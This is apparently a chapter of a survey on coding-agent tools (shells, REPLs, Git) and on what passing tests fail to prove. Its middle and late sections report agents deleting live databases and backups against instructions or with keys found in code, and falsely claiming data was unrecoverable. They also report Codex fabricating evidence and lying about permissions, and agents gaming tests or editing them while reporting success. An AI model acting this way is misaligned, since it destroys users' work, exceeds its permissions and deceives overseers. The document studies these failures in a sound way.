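The researchers expected the best set of tools to depend on the work, so they used two kinds of task. In 93 computation tasks, in areas such as data engineering and algorithms, the agent had to produce a result that a hidden program graded. The other 100 tasks were changes to existing projects from SWE-bench, whose Git history the researchers had deleted. Each agent attempted every task three times with each set of tools, for a total of almost 3,500 runs.

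The table compares `execute_code` with the cheaper of the two alternatives, which was the shell for computation and the default tools for SWE-bench.

| Tasks | Agent | Cost with `execute_code` | Pass rate with `execute_code` |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computation | Claude Code | −24.6% | no change |
| Computation | Codex | −6.7% (not significant) | +2.5 points (not significant) |
| SWE-bench | Claude Code | +14.4% (not significant) | −1.7 points (not significant) |
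| SWE-bench | Codex | −19.9% | +0.3 points (not significant) |

The choice of tools had no detectable effect on whether the agents succeeded. Judged by the majority of the three attempts, the outcome was the same with all three sets of tools on 91% to 99% of tasks, depending on the agent and the kind of task. But each comparison had only about 100 tasks, so a real difference of two or three percentage points could easily go unnoticed.

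The savings with Codex on SWE-bench came from doing several things in one script. Codex called its model about 18 times per run either way, but it made 17 tool calls instead of 23. The scripts could also print only the part of a result that Codex needed, and the 99th-percentile output of a single call fell from 40,154 characters to 16,736. Taking tools away didn't save money by itself, since Codex with the shell cost 4.8% more than Codex with its default tools.

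Claude Code's usual editor replaces a passage in one call. With `execute_code`, the agent had to write a Python script for every change, and it produced 40% more text on SWE-bench. The more it edited, the more extra text it wrote. But most of the extra cost came from tasks that it failed with at least one set of tools. On the 49 tasks it solved with all three sets, `execute_code` cost only 4.1% more, a difference that could be due to chance.

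The restriction clearly helped Claude Code with computation and Codex with changes to existing projects. It may have hurt Claude Code on difficult changes. The results could differ for another agent, because they depend on how each company's tools handle edits and long outputs. The researchers couldn't switch off Codex's editing tool, so they told Codex in the prompt not to use it, and it rarely did. All the computation tasks were in Python on Linux, and the researchers wrote them for this study.

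All three sets of tools could run code, so the study doesn't measure what happens when an agent can't.

### Holding a long input in a REPL

A REPL makes a much bigger difference when the input is too long for the model. Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025), in *Recursive Language Models*, stored the user's entire prompt as a variable in a Python REPL instead of giving it to the model. The method works like this:

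1. The harness tells the model how long the prompt is, shows it a short piece of the beginning and explains how to access the rest.
2. The model writes code that searches the prompt, cuts it into pieces or prints a passage.
3. The code can also call a language model on any piece, including inside a loop. A few lines of code can therefore start thousands of calls.
4. The REPL stores the results in variables, and the harness shows the model only a shortened version of anything the code prints.
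5. The run ends when the model puts its answer in a particular variable.

Zhang and colleagues tested this with GPT-5, which can take in about 272,000 tokens at once (a token is a short piece of text, often part of a word). Their tests included CodeQA, which has questions about codebases, and BrowseComp-Plus, whose questions require combining facts from several of 1,000 documents. In OOLONG, the model has to sort a long list of questions into categories and answer questions about the totals. In OOLONG-Pairs, it has to find all pairs of entries that meet a condition.

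| Method, all with GPT-5 | CodeQA | BrowseComp-Plus | OOLONG | OOLONG-Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model reads the input directly | 24.0 | 0.0 | 44.0 | 0.1 |
| REPL, no calls to other models | 58.0 | 88.0 | 36.0 | 43.9 |
| REPL with calls to a smaller model | 62.0 | 91.3 | 56.0 | 58.0 |
| Coding agent OpenCode, input in a file | 64.0 | 94.0 | 52.0 | 4.8 |

The new method improves on GPT-5's BrowseComp-Plus score mostly because the documents total 6 to 11 million tokens, too many for GPT-5 to read directly, so it scored zero. An ordinary coding agent did just as well as the new method once the researchers put the documents in a file it could search.

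OOLONG and OOLONG-Pairs are more interesting because their inputs fit in the model's context window. Code can count labels, but a model has to read each question and choose its label. On OOLONG, GPT-5 with a REPL did worse than GPT-5 reading the input directly when it couldn't call another model, but better when it could. On OOLONG-Pairs, using code to go through the pairs systematically greatly improved the results.

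The average cost was usually similar to that of the alternatives, but individual runs varied a lot. A run on BrowseComp-Plus cost $0.99 on average, with a standard deviation of $1.22, because some runs included long searches.

*Think, But Don't Overthink* (Wang, 2026) repeated part of the experiment with two other models and got mixed results. On OOLONG, DeepSeek v3.2 improved from 0% to 42.1% with the REPL, while Kimi K2 fell from 86.6% to 60.0%. When the task was to find one fact in a long text, both models scored 100% by reading the text and 85% to 90% with the REPL. Using the REPL also raised DeepSeek's average time on that task from 3.6 to 89.3 seconds. Wang ran only 20 examples per condition, once each. DeepSeek's 0% is also misleading, because in the run that Wang inspected, the model had found the answers but hadn't written them in the required format.

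Some models may need more practice with the REPL. *Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers* (Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab, 2026) tested two models on eight sets of tasks with long inputs. The older model, Qwen3-30B, averaged 22.6 when it read the inputs directly and only 15.3 when it used the REPL and calls to other models. The newer Qwen3.8-27B rose from 30.5 to 46.1 with the same change. The researchers then trained the newer model on about 9,500 example runs, which raised its average to 58.5 and cut the turns it needed per task from 18.4 to 6.5. That training may not carry over fully to other kinds of work, because the researchers designed the practice tasks to resemble the eight test sets.

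In another experiment, the researchers trained Qwen3-30B only on short inputs and then tested it on inputs 2 to 64 times longer. With the REPL, it often did nearly as well on the long inputs as on the short ones, since a loop that handles a hundred lines can also handle ten thousand. It did much worse on the long inputs when it had to read them directly.

### Long outputs, stuck commands and quotation marks

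Everything a command prints takes up space in the agent's context unless the harness cuts it. In one of the SWE-bench tasks, Codex used a broad keyword search that matched unrelated test data, and the output reached the harness's limit of about 40,000 characters. When Codex had only `execute_code`, it wrote a narrower search that returned 1,514 characters. A shell tool from the software company Pydantic shortens long output but tries to keep the end, which is where test programs usually print their summary.

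A command may never finish because it contains an infinite loop or is waiting for someone to type a password. Panchekha had to stop such commands by hand because the model couldn't, and proposed that the harness pause a command after a set time and let the model decide whether to continue. Pydantic's tool has time limits and gives each background process an ID so the model can check on it or stop it later.

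Keeping a shell session open makes it harder to tell when a command has finished. According to mini-SWE-agent's *FAQ*, the developers tried several ways to do this, and none was reliable. A bad command could also kill the session, and interrupting a command could garble the output of later ones. The developers therefore chose to run each command separately.

Quotation marks cause quieter errors. Suppose the agent has repaired `parse_price` from the earlier example and wants to try it from the shell:

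```
python -c "from shop.prices import parse_price; print(parse_price('$1,299.00'))"
```

This prints `299.0`. The function works, but inside double quotation marks Bash treats `$1` as a variable, which is empty here, so Python receives `,299.00`. An agent that doesn't notice this may start changing correct code. The same call typed into a Python REPL gives the right answer because Bash doesn't process it.

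### Windows and languages with poor tools

Sometimes an agent has a shell, but not the one it knows best. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026), an analysis of 20,574 real sessions, describes a user who asked an agent to put the latest code into production. The agent joined two commands with `&&`, as is normal in Bash. The command failed because the user's computer was running a version of PowerShell, Microsoft's shell, that doesn't accept `&&`. The agent then ran the two commands separately. The mistake delayed the user slightly and may have reduced their trust in the agent.

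Agents seem to have more trouble with Windows than with Linux. *OS-Bench* (2026) tests whether agents can adapt software written for one operating system to run on another. Every model did worse on the Windows tasks than it did on the Linux tasks with its best harness. GPT-5.6 Terra solved about 20% of the Linux tasks and 10.2% of the Windows tasks. Claude Sonnet 5 solved 23.1% of the Linux tasks with one harness and none of the Windows tasks.

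Those figures can't show how much of the difference comes from the shell, because the Windows tasks were different and the agents used a different harness for them. There were also only about 49 Windows tasks, so GPT-5.6 Terra's 10.2% represents five successes.

*RepoLaunch* (2026) has better evidence on the cause because it examines how agents failed. In a larger share of the failures on Windows, agents couldn't reproduce the bug or run the code. The programming was fairly easy, and often only involved changing file paths or translating Bash commands into PowerShell. This suggests that the main difficulty was the environment rather than the code. It doesn't show whether PowerShell is a worse tool for agents or just one that models have had less training on.

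The programmer Armin Ronacher suggests in *A Language For Agents* (2026) that a programming language's having good tools can matter as much to agents as the model's familiarity with the language. Models have seen a lot of Swift, Apple's programming language, but Ronacher finds that agents struggle with the tools for building Mac and iPhone apps. Zig is less common and changes often, yet agents manage passably if someone points them to the right documentation.

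Ronacher thinks agents work best when a single command shows whether everything is in order. TypeScript often falls short because a program can run even though the type checker rejects it, which leaves the agent with two conflicting results. Ronacher rates Go higher because a plain text search easily finds where a function comes from and the build tools can identify which tests need to run again.

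These are one programmer's impressions, and the few available numbers don't clearly support them. In *OS-Bench*, no agent solved more than 15% of the Go tasks on Linux, while 18 of the 24 tasks that Claude Opus 4.8 solved with one harness were in Rust. But *OS-Bench* tests moving programs between operating systems, which is unusual work, and the tasks in one language may have been harder than those in another. A fairer test would give agents the same task in several languages and count how many attempts they need.

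## How agents use version control

A shell or REPL lets an agent see the current state of the machine. Version control also lets it compare the project with earlier versions or restore them. Agents run Git from the same shell they use for everything else. In *Using Git with coding agents*, Willison finds them fluent in both its basic and advanced features.

Git does four main jobs for an agent:

| Job | Typical commands |
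|---|---|
| Seeing exactly what changed | `git diff`, `git status` |
| Undoing | `git restore`, `git revert` |
| Remembering across sessions | `git commit`, `git log`, `git show` |
| Keeping parallel agents apart | `git branch`, `git worktree`, `git merge` |

### Seeing what changed

Before committing the price fix from the earlier example, the agent could run `git diff`. Apart from a few header lines, Git would print this:

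```
 def parse_price(text):
-    return float(text.strip("$"))
+    return float(text.strip(" $").replace(",", ""))
```

The agent made two edits, but the diff shows only their combined effect. After fifty edits, a diff is much more reliable than the model's account of what it did, especially if the harness has replaced part of the conversation with a summary. A diff can also show changes the agent didn't mean to leave behind, such as a debugging message or a change to a test.

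Plain `git diff` leaves out new files that Git isn't tracking yet, and so does `git commit -am`, the command in the earlier example. If an agent moves the price code into a new file and commits this way, the tests pass on its own machine, where the file exists, and fail for everyone else. `git status` lists untracked files.

A diff also lets one agent check another's report. In *Thinking Before Thinking* (2026), a controlling agent assigns work to other agents and would normally receive only their written summaries. Each worker commits its code before returning, and the controller can use a read-only Git tool to inspect a commit or compare two workers' attempts. The tool cuts its output at 8,000 characters, so the controller can't simply read everything.

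### Undoing a change

The right way to undo a mistake depends on whether it is already in a commit and whether other people have copied that commit. *Your AI Just Force-Pushed Over a Day of Work. Now What?* compares three commands:

- `git restore shop/prices.py` discards uncommitted edits to the file.
- `git revert 3f9c2ab` adds a new commit that reverses the price fix. The old commit stays in the history, so this is safe after other people have copied it.
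- `git reset HEAD~1` moves the branch back by one commit. This can cause trouble if a colleague has already built on the commit that it removes.

An agent can try risky changes more safely after it has committed a working version. For example, it might rewrite `parse_price` to handle euros, find that six tests now fail, and restore the working version with one command instead of trying to remember what it changed.

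Restoring the files doesn't change the model's context, which still contains the failed attempt. The record of that attempt can stop the model from trying the same thing again, but Sinha and colleagues found that some models also imitate mistakes in their context. According to Anthropic, Claude Code's rewind menu lets the user restore the code, the conversation or both. *AgentRewind* (2026) describes a compromise in which the agent returns both to an earlier state but keeps information from abandoned attempts.

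An agent also has to detect a mistake before it can undo it. Many of the failures in Cuadron and Gupta's request chains stayed in the code because the agents treated their work as correct, and Git would have saved that code like any other.

### Remembering across sessions

Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* (2025) compares an agent's sessions to engineers working on a project in shifts, each arriving with no memory of the previous shift.

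Anthropic found that even Claude Opus 4.5 could not build a good web application over many sessions from a short request such as "build a clone of claude.ai". The agent tended to attempt everything at once and run out of context with a feature half built, so in the next session it had to guess what had happened. Later in a project, an agent starting a new session would see that some features worked and declare the job done.

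Anthropic's solution was to give the first session a different prompt from the rest. The first session writes a script that starts the application, a progress file called `claude-progress.txt` and a list of features to build, then makes the first commit. For the claude.ai clone, the list had more than 200 features, all marked as failing. Each later session follows a routine:

1. It reads the progress file, the feature list and the last 20 commit messages, using `git log --oneline -20`.
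2. It starts the application and tests the basic functions, in case the previous session broke something.
3. It chooses one unfinished feature, builds it and tests it.
4. It commits the result with a descriptive message and updates the progress file.

The progress file can hold notes that don't belong in the code, such as what to try next. A commit attaches a description to an exact state of the project, and the agent can return to that state if a later change goes wrong. Anthropic writes that the agent also wasted less time working out what had happened or getting the application running again.

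ZenML's *Long-Running Agent Harness for Multi-Context Software Development* (2025) points out that Anthropic published no measurements. The new routine also introduced the feature list, the startup script and better testing, so nobody can tell how much of the improvement came from the commits.

Part of the routine compensated for particular models' weaknesses. According to a 2026 follow-up from Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up too early as its context filled, so the harness kept starting fresh sessions. Opus 4.5 mostly didn't wrap up early, and Anthropic could run an entire build as one session with automatic summaries. The coding agent still had Git. Handing work from session to session may therefore matter less for a single long run than it did in 2025, though a user who comes back a week later will often start a new session.

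An agent can trust the changes in a commit more than the message, because Git computes the changes from the files while the model writes the message. An agent may mistakenly write "Fix price import" when the import is still broken, and a later session that reads only the log will treat it as fixed. `git show 3f9c2ab` prints the message and the changes together, so the next session can at least compare them.

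Agents can also change the history itself. Willison describes them rewriting old commit messages, combining several commits into one and removing a file from a past commit, and he recommends treating the history as a "deliberately authored story" about the project. A history edited this way is more useful to later readers, but less so as a record of exactly what an agent did and when.

### Keeping parallel agents apart

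Suppose one agent is adding currencies to the shop's software while another speeds up the import. If both work in the same folder, each may run its tests while the other is halfway through an edit, and see failures it didn't cause. Conductor's *How we built checkpointing*, a post by a company that makes software for running several agents, also warns that when two agents share a workspace, their changes get mixed and nobody can undo them separately.

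Branches alone don't solve this, because a folder can have only one branch open at a time. A worktree is a second folder with its own files and its own branch, connected to the same history:

```
git worktree add ../shop-currency -b currency
```

The first agent can now work in `shop-currency` while the second stays in the original folder. When the currency work is ready, someone runs `git merge currency` in the original folder to combine it with the second agent's work. Anthropic's *Common workflows* recommends worktrees for running several Claude Code sessions in parallel.

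Git can automatically merge changes to different parts of a file. If two agents changed the same lines, Git marks the conflict, and whoever is merging decides how to resolve it. Willison finds that agents handle even complicated conflicts well because they can work out what each side was trying to do. He recommends running the tests before completing the merge.

The tests are necessary even when Git reports no conflict. If one agent renames `parse_price` to `parse_amount` while the other adds a new call to `parse_price`, the edits are on different lines, so Git merges them. The program crashes when it reaches the new call.

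Worktrees also separate only files, so two agents that use the same test database can still delete each other's records. With suitable precautions, though, quite large teams can share a codebase. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini describes 16 agents that wrote a working C compiler together.

### Finding the commit that caused a bug

Git's history can also show when a bug first appeared. Suppose the price import worked in version 2.3 but fails now, 1,000 commits later. `git bisect` finds the commit responsible by repeatedly halving the range:

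```
git bisect start HEAD v2.3
git bisect run python -m pytest -q /tmp/test_prices.py
```

The first line gives Git a bad commit (`HEAD`, the current one) and a good one (`v2.3`). Git then checks out the commit in the middle and runs the test. If the test fails, that commit or an earlier one introduced the bug. If it passes, a later one did. Each test halves the number of commits left to check, so finding the one that introduced the bug takes about 10 tests for 1,000 commits and about 20 for a million.

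Git judges each commit only by the script's exit code. 0 means good, 125 means the script can't test the commit, perhaps because it doesn't compile, and most other codes mean bad. This is why the test in the example is in `/tmp`, outside the project. If it were only in the project's latest commit, it would disappear whenever Git checked out an older one. Pytest would then report a missing file and return a nonzero exit code, Git would count every old commit as bad, and the search would end at a commit just after version 2.3 that didn't cause the bug.

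An unreliable test causes similar trouble. One wrong result sends the search into the wrong half, and later tests can't correct the mistake. If a test gives the wrong answer 5% of the time, all ten answers are right only about 60% of the time. At 10%, the chance is about 35%. The method also assumes that the bug appeared once and stayed, so it can mislead if someone fixed the bug and it later came back.

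Willison points out that having to write a test script puts many programmers off using `git bisect`, and that agents can write it for them. But some bugs are hard to test for. In *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding* (2026), Dan Luu describes giving Codex a range of dates and asking it to find the commit behind a bug in how a user interface responded. The code had no tests, so `git bisect` couldn't do the search automatically.

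Codex first named a commit from after that range, which couldn't be right. It then named one or two others that were obviously wrong, and finally a plausible one. When Luu asked for proof, Codex reported that it had written a test confirming its answer. Luu asked for a video of the bug in the normal browser test environment. Codex falsely said it lacked permission and offered a video from a different setup instead. The video showed the feature working before the commit and failing after it. Luu then tried both versions by hand and found that Codex had built an artificial browser environment to produce the bug.

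This was a single case with a 2025 model. The search lacked a reliable test, whose exit codes would have decided each step, so Codex supplied both the answer and the evidence for it. Luu discovered the problem only by trying to reproduce the bug.

### What Git can't bring back

Willison's statement that "everything in git can always be undone" is nearly true of committed work, but much of what an agent can destroy was never committed. Git usually keeps a commit for at least a few weeks even when a branch no longer includes it, and an agent can find it through the reflog, a local record of where each branch has pointed.

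| What the agent does | Can Git restore what was there? |
|---|---|
| Commits a bad change | Yes, with `git revert` |
| Runs `git reset --hard` | Committed work, through the reflog. Uncommitted edits are usually lost |
| Runs `git restore .` | No, if the edits were never staged or committed |
| Runs `git clean -fd`, which deletes untracked files | No |
| Replaces a shared branch with `git push --force` | Yes, if some computer still has the old commits |
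| Deletes the project folder, including Git's hidden `.git` folder | Only from another copy, such as one on GitHub |
| Deletes records from a database | No. This takes a database backup |
| Sends an email or deploys a faulty program | No. Deploying an older version stops further damage, but doesn't correct orders already processed |

Several of these are Git commands, and an agent may run them with good intentions. Suppose the user has spent the morning on the shop's checkout page without committing anything. The agent changes another file, then undoes the change with `git restore .`, which resets every tracked file in the folder. This discards the user's morning of work along with the agent's edits. Naming only the file the agent had changed would have avoided this, as would committing the user's work before the agent started.

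Some harnesses therefore save the project automatically. Conductor saves the current commit, staged changes and all other files, including untracked ones. Claude Code's checkpoints cover less. According to Anthropic, they record edits made with Claude's file editing tools but not changes made by shell commands, so rewinding cannot undo edits an agent makes with `sed`. They also usually miss edits by subagents (helper agents working for the main one). By default, Claude Code deletes checkpoints about 30 days after a session last saved one, and Anthropic tells users to keep using Git as well.

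Git and Claude Code's file copies also can't restore the memory of running programs, including the data set from the earlier example that took four minutes to load into a REPL. Some research systems, such as DeltaBox, save this memory along with the files.

### Four cases of deleted data

In the best-known case, in July 2025, a coding agent deleted a live database that held records on about 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies. The agent came from Replit, a company that hosts software as well as helping people write it. Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for software founders, was using it to build an application and had told it to make no more changes without permission. After the deletion, the agent told Lemkin that the data could not be recovered, but he tried Replit's rollback feature and it worked. Replit responded by separating development databases from live ones.

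The agent was wrong about whether it could undo the damage, and a user who trusted the agent might have started rebuilding the data by hand. The recovery worked because Replit kept restorable copies of the database, and it did not use the code's version history.

*An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database* (Mallett, 2026) reports that in April 2026 an agent in the code editor Cursor deleted a company's database in nine seconds. *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds* (Smith, 2026) identifies the company as the startup PocketOS. According to Smith, the agent was doing a routine task when it found an access key in the code. It used the key to reach the live database and deleted it along with the backups, which offered little protection because the agent had permission to delete them.

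Three months later, Claude Opus 5 mistook a live database for a test one and destroyed it. Antipov (2026) reports in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*, an article on a Russian security site, that backups recovered only part of the data, and blames the unrestricted permissions the developer had given the agent. Backups often can't restore everything, because a copy made at midnight doesn't include the next morning's orders.

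In the fourth case, which involved ordinary files, Fadilpašić (2026), in *'I broke something'*, reports that Claude Code deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* attributes the loss to junctions, which are folders that are really links to other folders. A deletion that follows the link instead of removing it can destroy files far outside the folder the agent meant to clear. Git can restore deleted files only if somebody had committed them and a copy of the history survives, and many files on a computer aren't in any Git project.

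These cases can't show how often agents destroy data, because the news covers the failures and not the routine deletions that go well. But they suggest which precautions matter. An agent that can't reach the live database can't delete it by mistake, and a backup is much safer if the agent's account can't change it.

### Does version control help agents succeed?

No published study seems to have cleanly compared the same agent on the same tasks with and without Git, but several come close.

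*SWE-Adept* (He and Roy, 2026) describes a harness that makes heavy use of Git. The agent lists one or more possible fixes and gives each its own branch. It breaks each fix into small steps and commits after every step. If a fix starts well and then goes wrong, the agent can return to the last good step and continue on a new branch. It refers to steps by name, and the harness looks up the matching commits and runs the Git commands.

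He and Roy tested whether ordinary Git commands would work as well, using Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the 300 tasks of SWE-bench Lite and 200 tasks from SWE-bench Pro:

| Harness | Lite | Pro |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent | 66.0% | 39.5% |
| SWE-agent, prompted to use Git commands | 67.0% | 37.0% |
| SWE-Adept with its own Git tools | 71.3% | 45.0% |
| SWE-Adept with ordinary Git commands | 69.0% | 41.5% |

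Telling SWE-agent to use Git made little difference. Averaged over two runs, the agent solved about three more tasks on Lite and five fewer on Pro, so the changes could easily be due to chance. He and Roy attribute the drop on Pro to mistakes in long sequences of Git commands and to difficulty tracking many commits as the context grows.

SWE-Adept did worse with ordinary Git commands than with its special Git tools. Its scores fell to almost the same level as when He and Roy replaced its whole bug-fixing agent with SWE-agent's (68.7% and 41.5%). The special tools may therefore account for most of the improvement from SWE-Adept's own bug-fixing agent. But the version with ordinary commands also lost the stored record of which commit belonged to which step, so the experiment can't show how much of the drop came from losing the tools and how much from losing the record.

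All four versions had version control. Even plain SWE-agent has a shell and could presumably run Git at any time. The results are therefore about how an agent should use Git and don't show how well it would do without it.

*Coherence Collapse* (2026) estimates what agents lose by not saving good work. It examines 97 failed attempts at SWE-bench Verified tasks in which the agent came close to the human fix and then spoiled it. In five of them, the agent had written exactly the human fix, apart from spacing, and all five of these versions passed when the researchers ran the official tests. Saving each version that passed the tests would have rescued these attempts. Another 25 came close enough that saving might have helped, so it could have rescued at most 30 of the 97.

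In practice the gain would probably be smaller, because an agent doesn't have the official tests. It could save every version, but it would need good tests of its own to identify a correct one, and agents often write poor tests.

The largest reported effect comes from a different kind of work, preparing a computer to run a project, for example by installing the libraries it needs. *HerAgent* (2026) tests a harness for this that groups commands into blocks with a common purpose, saves the state between blocks and returns to a saved state to make repairs. It succeeded on 90.7% of tasks, but on only 53.7% when the researchers replaced this method of recovery with one that rolled back commands. Dividing the work into blocks of a fixed length, regardless of purpose, also hurt performance. This suggests that it matters where an agent saves its work, and a programmer would give similar advice about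 commits. Both recovery methods could roll back, so the 37-point difference doesn't measure the benefit of having rollback.

Saving also takes time. In *RippleCP* (2026), creating a checkpoint took 4.4 seconds on average and restoring one took 9.7. To decide when a checkpoint is worth the time, the paper proposes running two copies of a task from the same point, saving a checkpoint in only one, letting both reach the same failure and comparing how they recover. The copy without the new checkpoint can still return to an older one, so the comparison measures the value of one more checkpoint.

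It is therefore still unknown how much Git helps agents succeed and which of its four jobs matters most. SWE-bench may be a poor test of this because each task starts from a clean commit and usually fits in one session, so the agent has little to remember and no parallel work to merge. An agent without Git could also copy `prices.py` to `prices_old.py` before editing it, as people did before version control. A better experiment would use projects that last many sessions, block Git in half of them, and record whether the agents start copying files themselves.

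## What passing checks leave unproved

An agent that has broken its own code can use Git to go back to the last version that passed the tests. This only helps if that version did what the user wanted. Premise 5 of the argument for outside feedback similarly assumes that what a tool returns is relevant to what the user wants. A failed test usually gives the agent something to fix, but a passing test can show much less than it seems to about whether the code does what the user wants.

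### Running, passing and being right

Suppose the shop's owner asks for free shipping on orders of $50 or more and a $5 charge on everything else. A colleague has written two tests. A $20 order should cost $5 to ship, and an $80 order should ship free. Here are four ways to write the body of the function `shipping(total)`:

| Code | Runs | Passes both tests | Does what the owner asked |
|---|---|---|---|
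| `return 5` | Yes | No | No |
| `return 0 if total == 80 else 5` | Yes | Yes | No, only $80 orders ship free |
| `return 0 if total > 50 else 5` | Yes | Yes | No, a $50 order pays $5 |
| `return 0 if total >= 50 else 5` | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Only the first version fails the tests. If orders range from $0 to $1,000 in whole cents, there are 100,001 possible totals, and the tests cover two of them.

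Even the last version may not be what the owner wants. For example, a customer might use a $10 discount code on $55 of goods. The owner probably has an opinion on whether that order should ship free, but neither the request nor the tests contain it.

A check can also report success without examining the code. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) therefore separates the question of whether a check ran properly on the right version of the code from the question of whether it can distinguish good behavior from bad. The first question is easy to overlook. *VerifierBench* (Yin, Chen et al., 2026) screened 37 tasks from Terminal-Bench, a popular benchmark, and found that in 35 of them the program that read the test results counted skipped tests as passes.

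### Building to the test

*Building to the Test* (Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz, 2026) studied a case in which the tests were correct and the request was clear. The three Microsoft researchers gave coding agents a working data table, the kind that lets people sort rows and resize columns on a web page. The table was written in React, a popular web framework, and the agents had to rebuild it in another framework, Angular, as a library that other programmers could reuse.

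The researchers had 222 tests that operated the table in a browser and compared its behavior with the original's. A browser can't display a library by itself, so the tests needed a demo page that used the library solely for testing.

The agents were GitHub's Copilot with Claude Opus 4.7 and with GPT-5.5. Each attempted the task three times under each of three conditions:

- It had no access to the tests.
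- It could run the tests and see which ones passed, but could not read their code. The instructions called the tests "a development aid, not as the goal".
- It could run the tests, but the instructions left out that warning and some of the advice on how to work.

All the instructions asked for reusable parts and ruled out a single large demo.

The researchers then checked four features in each result: selecting rows, sorting, resizing columns and moving around with the keyboard. For each, they looked at whether the demo used the library's code or had its own copy.

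| Agent | Measure | No tests | Tests and warning | Tests, no warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Tests passed, of 222 | 165–189 | 222 | 222 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Runs that bypassed the library | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| GPT-5.5 | Tests passed, of 222 | 148–173 | 161–222 | 221–222 |
| GPT-5.5 | Runs that bypassed the library | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

Without the tests, the agents wrote real but incomplete libraries. When they had the tests, 11 of 12 runs scored 221 or 222, but in seven of those 11 the agent had put at least one feature directly into the demo. In the twelfth run, GPT-5.5 never used the tests. It wrote a real library and scored 161.

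Across the 12 runs with access to the tests, the demo bypassed the library for 20 of 48 features. The library had no working version of eight of these. It had working versions of the other 12, but the demo never used them.

To confirm this, the researchers disabled the library's code for each of those 12 features and ran the tests again. The results didn't change. In one GPT-5.5 run, all 29 tests of column resizing still passed. When the researchers did the same to a Claude run whose demo did use the library, 12 of the 29 tests failed.

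The agents' closing messages didn't reveal the problem. In one run, GPT-5.5 put everything into a single file of 1,758 lines, with no library. It still reported a finished table with sorting, selection and resizing, and said that all 222 tests had passed.

The tests checked the table's behavior accurately, but they couldn't detect where the code was. A demo written by someone else would have exposed the missing libraries. The researchers wrote such demos to score the runs without tests, because those agents hadn't made any. Eighteen runs of one task can't show how common the problem is or whether the warning helped, and other kinds of software may not need a demo.

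In *AgentSWE*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap on more varied work. They asked coding agents to build other agents for jobs such as translating scientific PDFs. Each coding agent received written requirements and two example cases to practice on. The researchers then tested each finished agent on six hidden cases, which also covered requirements the examples left out.

Eleven of these runs finished with at least 90 out of 100 on the examples but averaged 9.9 on the hidden cases. One run produced a program with its two examples written into it. Overfitting wasn't the only problem. Across all the newly built agents, 58% of the hidden-case runs the researchers traced failed basic checks, mostly because the program crashed or ran out of time.

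The examples were still useful. Providing two examples instead of none raised the average hidden-case score by 34 points on one task and 29 on another. Providing four instead of two didn't help with PDF translation, and the score for making slides fell from 33.5 to 15.2. With only three runs per condition, that drop may be partly due to chance. A language model graded the hidden cases, so these scores are less exact than test results.

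### Tests that contradict the request

Agents may also have to choose between the tests and the request. Ziqian Zhong, Aditi Raghunathan and Nicholas Carlini built ImpossibleBench in 2025 to measure what agents do in that case. They took existing programming tasks, including some from SWE-bench, and changed the tests to contradict the written description. In the shipping example, a test might require an $80 order to cost $5 to ship. An agent can pass only by ignoring the request or tampering with the tests.

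Leading models often passed anyway, and more capable models tended to pass more often. Some edited the tests, while others added special cases for the tests' inputs, as the second version of `shipping` did. Giving stricter instructions, hiding the tests, and letting the agent stop and report the problem each reduced this behavior.

When the tests contradict the description, following the tests can be honest. In a real project, they may reflect a later decision that nobody added to the description. But an agent that notices the contradiction should mention it, because the user can't tell from a passing result that the agent had to choose between the two.

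Agents have behaved similarly without contradictory tests. Ma and colleagues report that in ProgramBench, a 2026 benchmark in which agents rebuild existing programs, the developers flagged 20% to 36% of stronger models' runs for cheating. The agents in *Building to the Test* are a different case, since they could have passed every test by building the library properly.

### Would the maintainers accept the change?

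Open-source projects have maintainers, who decide which changes become part of the software. They may reject a change that passes the tests because it is hard to read, ignores the project's conventions or duplicates an existing function.

The research organization METR (2026) asked four maintainers from three SWE-bench projects to review 296 changes by AI agents, most of which had passed the official tests. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human fixes that the projects had accepted. They didn't know which changes came from people.

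Maintainers accepted only 68% of the human fixes, so METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%. A model with a 34% acceptance rate, for instance, would get an adjusted score of 50%. Even after this adjustment, maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the agents' changes that passed the tests. Scores based on maintainers' decisions were on average about 24 percentage points lower than scores based on the tests.

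Some of the rejections were for poor code quality. Others were for changes that broke something else or didn't fix the original problem. The latter are more serious for premise 5, because the code had passed the tests but didn't work.

The study may make agents look worse than they would in practice, because they had one attempt, while human programmers usually revise a change after a reviewer comments. METR thinks better prompting could fix many of the problems. But the maintainers had instructions to overlook missing tests, which favored the agents. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025.

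In *Introducing FrontierCode*, Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) turned the maintainers' question into a benchmark. They did this for Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) describes the current version. More than 20 open-source developers wrote tasks and grading criteria for projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each task. Some criteria are blocking, so a change that fails one scores zero. Any other change receives a weighted total of the criteria it meets.

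The requests are deliberately incomplete. One might mention a bug in one part of the program when the same bug exists in another. For example, if asked to fix how the shop imports prices, a thorough agent would also check whether the refund page has the same bug. Tests written only for the import would pass whether or not the agent checked.

| Model | Score on version 2.0 | Score on version 1.1 |
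|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.5% | 54.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.8% | 53.3% |
| Grok 4.7 | 28.6% | 47.6% |
| Kimi K3 | 17.7% | 44.2% |

These figures are averages of partial scores, not acceptance rates. A change that misses one blocking criterion can score zero even if it is otherwise good.

Human approval doesn't prove that code is correct either. In 80% of the tasks, the benchmark's reference solution differs from the change the project originally accepted. Cognition explains that its reviews often found subtle cases the original change had missed, including a security hole in one project.

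### Can agents write better checks?

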